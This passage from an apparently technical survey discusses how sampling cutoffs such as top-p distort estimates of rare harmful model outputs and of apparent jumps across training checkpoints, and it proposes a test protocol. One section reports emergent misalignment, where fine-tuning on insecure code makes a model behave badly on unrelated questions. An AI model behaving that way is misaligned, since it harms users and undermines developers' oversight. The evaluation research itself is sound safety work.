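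Importance sampling works with any wording, but it can magnify a judge's mistakes. In the three-response example, a refusal has a weight of 2, thousands of times the weight of either harmful answer. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal in 100 samples as harmful, that mistake would add 2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%. Evaluators can guard against this by reading the few responses marked as harmful that have the largest weights, since those affect the estimate most.

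Only evaluators with enough access to a model can use the more efficient methods. Angell and colleagues changed the target model's internal activations, which requires its weights. They suggest that later versions of their method might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of a response. As the previous section described, Anthropic offers outside users neither for its newest models. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, could measure Claude's probabilities from inside the company. Outside evaluators who can only collect text have to sample repeatedly, under whatever cutoff the company applies.

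## Sudden jumps during training and how to test them

Suppose a developer measures how often a model gives a harmful answer at five checkpoints and gets 0%, 0%, 0%, 16% and 30%. The model may have changed abruptly after the third checkpoint, or the behaviour may have grown steadily until it passed the sampling cutoff. Since 2023, researchers have similarly debated whether larger models gain abilities suddenly or only appear to because of how they are scored.

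### Jumps that come from scoring

Researchers call an ability emergent if large models have it, small ones lack it, and the small models' results gave no hint that it was coming. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these apparent leaps. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $a$, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the average score is

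$$a^L$$

With five tokens, the score rises from 3% to 59% as $a$ goes from 50% to 90%. When $a$ is below 30%, the score is below 0.25%, so a small test would report zero.

Another researcher had listed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. Exact String Match requires the whole answer to be right. Under Multiple Choice Grade, a model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden gains became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They did not claim that every emergent ability is an illusion.

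Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict scoring and drew far more samples. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers until a set number $r$ are correct, then estimates the success rate as $r$ divided by the number generated. For most tasks it stops after at most 100,000 attempts. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On one programming problem, the three smallest never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. An ordinary test would probably have given all six a score of zero. Using only the smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted that the largest would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990%.

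Hu and colleagues found that success rates grew faster than the usual scaling law predicts on five of eight tasks with unusual patterns. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models scored zero even after 100,000 attempts per question. With 20 questions per task, a score of zero means the average success rate is below 0.00015% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to the sampler they used, which they describe as random sampling without giving a temperature or cutoff. If there was a cutoff, it could have made success impossible in some of these cases, regardless of the number of attempts.

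### How a cutoff differs from strict scoring

Strict scoring makes a smooth curve steep, while a sampling cutoff adds a sudden jump. The table shows how three measurements change when a token's probability rises by two percentage points, assuming that each position has only two possible tokens, one right and one wrong.

| Probability of the right token | Five tokens all right, no cutoff | Multiple Choice Grade, one token | One token right, top-p 0.9 |
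|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.0006% | 0 | 0 |
| 11% | 0.0016% | 0 | 11% |
| 49% | 2.8% | 0 | 49% |
| 51% | 3.5% | 100% | 51% |
| 89% | 55.8% | 100% | 89% |
| 91% | 62.4% | 100% | 100% |

The strict five-token score never jumps, so each change in it gets smaller if the developer saves checkpoints closer together. Multiple Choice Grade jumps at the 50% threshold, as greedy decoding does. Top-p sampling jumps at 10% and again at 90%, and more checkpoints or samples can't remove either jump.

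When strict scoring is combined with top-p, the jump at 90% matters more than the jump at 10%. For a five-token answer, the jump at 10% raises the score only from zero to 0.001%. But if all five tokens pass 90% together, top-p removes every wrong alternative at once, and the score jumps from about 59% to 100%. A cutoff can therefore make a model seem to master a task suddenly, as well as making a rare behaviour seem to appear suddenly.

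*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. A test that counts how often a hidden score $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ reports

$$A = \mathbb{P}\{Z > \tau\}$$

If $Z$ has a single value for each model, $A$ jumps from 0 to 1 when that value passes $\tau$, but if $Z$ varies across prompts, $A$ can rise gradually as more prompts pass $\tau$. The same work recommends checking whether an apparent jump survives a change of metric, data subset or prompt, and whether some mechanism inside the model explains it. For sampled behaviour, these checks should also include a change of cutoff.

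### Jumps without any sampling

A sharp jump doesn't prove that a cutoff was involved. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, whose work on near-synonyms appears in the worked example, read a small model's probabilities after every training step. For a sentence that should end in "longing", with "yearning" as the main rival, the probabilities changed little until the ninth step, when the probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. A sampling cutoff could not have caused this jump because they read the probabilities directly, without sampling.

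The leap from 50% to 95% requires the log-odds to rise by ln 19, or about 2.9, so the model's actual scores must have changed a great deal in that step. This makes Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's explanation doubtful. They attribute the leap to the softmax because their measure of the gap between the two words rose by only 0.009, but they computed that gap from word vectors rescaled to the same length, which don't give the model's actual scores.

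The study also contains a small example of a cutoff creating a jump. Its main measure compares the correct word with its rival using only tokens in the top-p 0.95 set. On a sentence ending in "shock", this measure seemed to jump because the tokens in the set changed. When the researchers kept the original set throughout training, the curve was smooth. A change in the set can't explain the leap for "longing", because rescaling a set with at least 95% of the probability can raise 0.50 only to about 0.53. With only ten sentences, the study shows that both kinds of jump can happen but not how common they are.

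Other measurements without sampling also suggest abrupt change. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two collections of exam questions. Performance began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level, even when the measure was the probability of the correct option. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small models whose loss on simple algorithmic tasks stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. The models' attention patterns had been improving gradually before the fall, so even a real jump in performance can follow gradual changes inside the model.

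Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that such transitions occur even in tiny models. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, average word length, the number of correctly spelled words and several measures of vocabulary all changed together, while the loss showed no sudden change. Hong and Hong say that Schaeffer and colleagues' objection does not apply because these measures are continuous.

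That reply is only partly convincing. A word counts as correct only if every character is right, so the count rises as steeply as Exact String Match. If the words come from sampled text, a cutoff could also affect them by removing unlikely characters. Several measures changed at once, which is some evidence of a real reorganisation, but all of them depend on the model forming whole words. Repeating the analysis under several cutoffs would make the case stronger.

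Whether a jump appears can also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models from different random starts. In one experiment, they partly reset a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture containing 10% exam questions. One group of runs stayed near zero accuracy because the models never learned the answer format, while another reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The average over many runs changed more smoothly than the most common result, so a developer with one run could mistake a lucky start for a threshold that every model crosses.

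### Jumps in safety measurements

Safety researchers already use checkpoint series to decide when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They sampled three completions for each of 240 prompts at temperature 1, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The gap in scores between DeepSeek-V3.1 and a copy trained on secure code stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. By then the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task, so they recommend stopping early.

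Their "safe" checkpoint is the last one without a statistically significant difference, so it could still show the behaviour. If 1% of completions fell from 10 to 0, the average score would drop by only 0.1, probably too little to detect with 720 completions. By comparison, the final differences for DeepSeek-V3.1 were 3.1 and 4.4 points in two runs. Early stopping clearly avoids most of the damage, but the behaviour may have been slowly becoming more common before the sharp start of the curve. The last safe checkpoint also varied between runs. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

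No published study appears to follow one behaviour through a series of checkpoints under several cutoffs. The available sweeps test finished models, mostly for quality. *Writer-R1* (2026) found that changing top-p made little difference to a writing model's scores. *PennyCoder* (2025) found a large effect for a model that writes quantum-computing programs. At temperature 1, the model passed 33.3% of the tests with top-p 0.5 but only 5.7% with top-p 1.0. Neither sweep can show whether a cutoff would change when a behaviour first appears during training, so the effect in the worked example remains a prediction from the arithmetic.

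### A test for a checkpoint series

Anyone with the checkpoints' weights can run the missing experiment:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the prompts, their exact formatting and several reference responses for both refusals and harmful answers.
2. At each checkpoint, sample at temperature 1 with every cutoff off, and judge the complete responses.
3. Feed the reference responses through each checkpoint with teacher forcing. At the token that begins the behaviour, record its probability, its rank and the mass above it, which is the total probability of all higher-ranked tokens. Save the scores for the whole vocabulary at that position.
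4. Use the saved scores to calculate the behaviour rate under several cutoffs, including the one that produced the original jump.
5. Check whether the behaviour first appears at a different checkpoint under each cutoff. Then draw real samples under at least two of the cutoffs to confirm the calculation.
6. Report every zero with an upper bound, and say whether the cutoff excluded the behaviour token.

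The rank and the mass above the token are enough to tell whether a cutoff keeps it. For top-k the rank alone decides, and top-p keeps a token exactly when

$$\text{mass above the token} < p$$

These numbers hold only at temperature 1. If the software applies a different temperature before top-p, the evaluator must recompute the probabilities from the saved scores before adding them up.

The calculation should also combine top-k and top-p in the same way as the software. *Asymptotic Semantic Collapse in Hierarchical Optimization* (2026) gives an algorithm in which top-p uses the original probabilities even after top-k has removed some tokens. Other programs rescale the remaining probabilities before applying top-p. Suppose the tokens ranked above a given token have a total probability of 0.88, and top-k keeps 97% of the probability. Rescaling raises that total to 0.907, so top-p 0.9 would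 exclude a token it would otherwise keep.

The next table shows the test applied to the developer's five checkpoints, again with one refusal token and one behaviour token at temperature 1. In the gradual model, the probability of the behaviour doubles or nearly doubles from each checkpoint to the next, while in the sudden model it stays at 0.01% and then jumps.

| Model and cutoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
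|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, full distribution | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 30% |
| Gradual, top-p 0.99 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 30% |
| Gradual, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 16% | 30% |
| Gradual, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 30% |
| Sudden, full distribution | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16% | 30% |
| Sudden, top-p 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 30% |

The two models look identical under top-p 0.9. Raising $p$ separates them, because the gradual model's first harmful answers appear earlier, at checkpoint 3 and then at checkpoint 1, while the sudden model's stay at checkpoint 4. Lowering $p$ to 0.8 does not separate them, because it delays the first harmful answers to checkpoint 5 in both models. The cutoff had been hiding 8 points of the gradual model's 16-point jump and the other 8 are new, whereas nearly all 16 points are new in the sudden model.

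An evaluator can check whether samples meant to come from the full distribution were drawn with a cutoff left on by mistake. The evaluator can use the saved scores to calculate how often the first token should fall outside the top-p 0.95 set. If that rate is 3%, about 30 of 1,000 responses should start with such a token. If none do, a cutoff was almost certainly still active.

Another check doesn't require knowing which token begins the behaviour. The total variation distance between two checkpoints is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities:

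$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_1(i) - P_2(i)|$$

No set of tokens can gain more probability than $D$. Between checkpoints 3 and 4 of the gradual model, $D$ is 8 percentage points, so the sampling settings must account for at least half of the measured 16-point jump. This first-token version works only if the first token determines the behaviour. To calculate $D$ for longer texts, the evaluator has to compare the probabilities of whole responses, which must be estimated from samples.

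*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) used distances of this kind to search for abrupt changes in Pythia's training. It compared ten-token continuations from neighbouring checkpoints and found three clear peaks with short prompts such as "I" and "?". Each peak came from a single odd checkpoint, after which the model returned almost to its earlier behaviour. An evaluator should therefore compare the checkpoints on either side of a jump before calling it lasting.

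### Reporting zeros

When samples from the full distribution contain no cases of a behaviour, an evaluator still needs an upper bound on its rate, either averaged across prompts or for a single prompt, depending on the claim. Suppose an evaluator draws 50 responses to each of 200 prompts and none of the 10,000 is harmful. With 95% confidence, the average rate across those prompts is below about 0.03%, but the rate for any single prompt is only known to be below 5.8%. The single-prompt bound matters more if the behaviour depends heavily on the wording of the request.

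When a cutoff causes the zero, the evaluator can report the token's probability instead of a statistical bound. "Zero under top-p 0.9, with the behaviour token at 8% in the full distribution" is far more informative than "0 out of 10,000". If that token leads to the harmful answer only half the time, the evaluator should report that too, because the token then adds 4 percentage points to the behaviour rate instead of 8.

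Accidental matches can also distort measurements of very low rates. Hu and colleagues asked models to name films from emoji and counted an answer as correct if it contained the title. A model could then be marked correct by luck if the title was a common word, such as "it", so they removed those questions. Small and large models had similar success rates on them. An evaluator who searches responses for a harmful keyword could similarly report a rise in the behaviour when only the word has become more common.

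### Long reasoning and behaviours with no clear first token

The recalculation works best when the decision comes early. To estimate the rate of a longer behaviour under a cutoff, the evaluator can sample responses from the full distribution, discard any that contain an excluded token, and reweight the rest, as in importance sampling. Suppose the cutoff removes an average of 3% of the probability at each token. About 54% of 20-token responses would remain, but with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, fewer than one in $10^{26}$ would, so no realistic sample would contain a usable response. For responses this long, the evaluator must instead draw new samples under each cutoff at each checkpoint, which takes much more compute.

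Sampling from the full distribution can also understate behaviours that need a long, coherent answer. PennyCoder's pass rate fell by 83% when top-p went from 0.5 to 1.0 at temperature 1. If its programs were 200 tokens long, a 0.9% chance of a fatal error at each token would be enough to explain the fall. A harmful plan that needs thousands of correct steps could therefore appear earlier in training with a cutoff than without one.

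Some behaviours, such as flattery, have no distinctive first token and can begin with almost any word. Even a fixed answer may be split into tokens in several ways. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's tokeniser can represent "123" as one, two or three tokens. Adding up the known openings, as some of the refusal studies did, misses any that nobody thought of.

The answers that follow an opening can also change during training. Suppose "Sure" keeps a probability of 20%, but the share of its continuations that are harmful rises from 5% to 90%. Harmful answers that begin with "Sure" then rise from 1% to 18% of all answers, although the first-token probabilities haven't changed. An evaluator who tracked only the opening would miss the rise, and one who saw it in the samples might wrongly attribute it to the cutoff. Sampling complete continuations from the same opening at each checkpoint would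 reveal the change.
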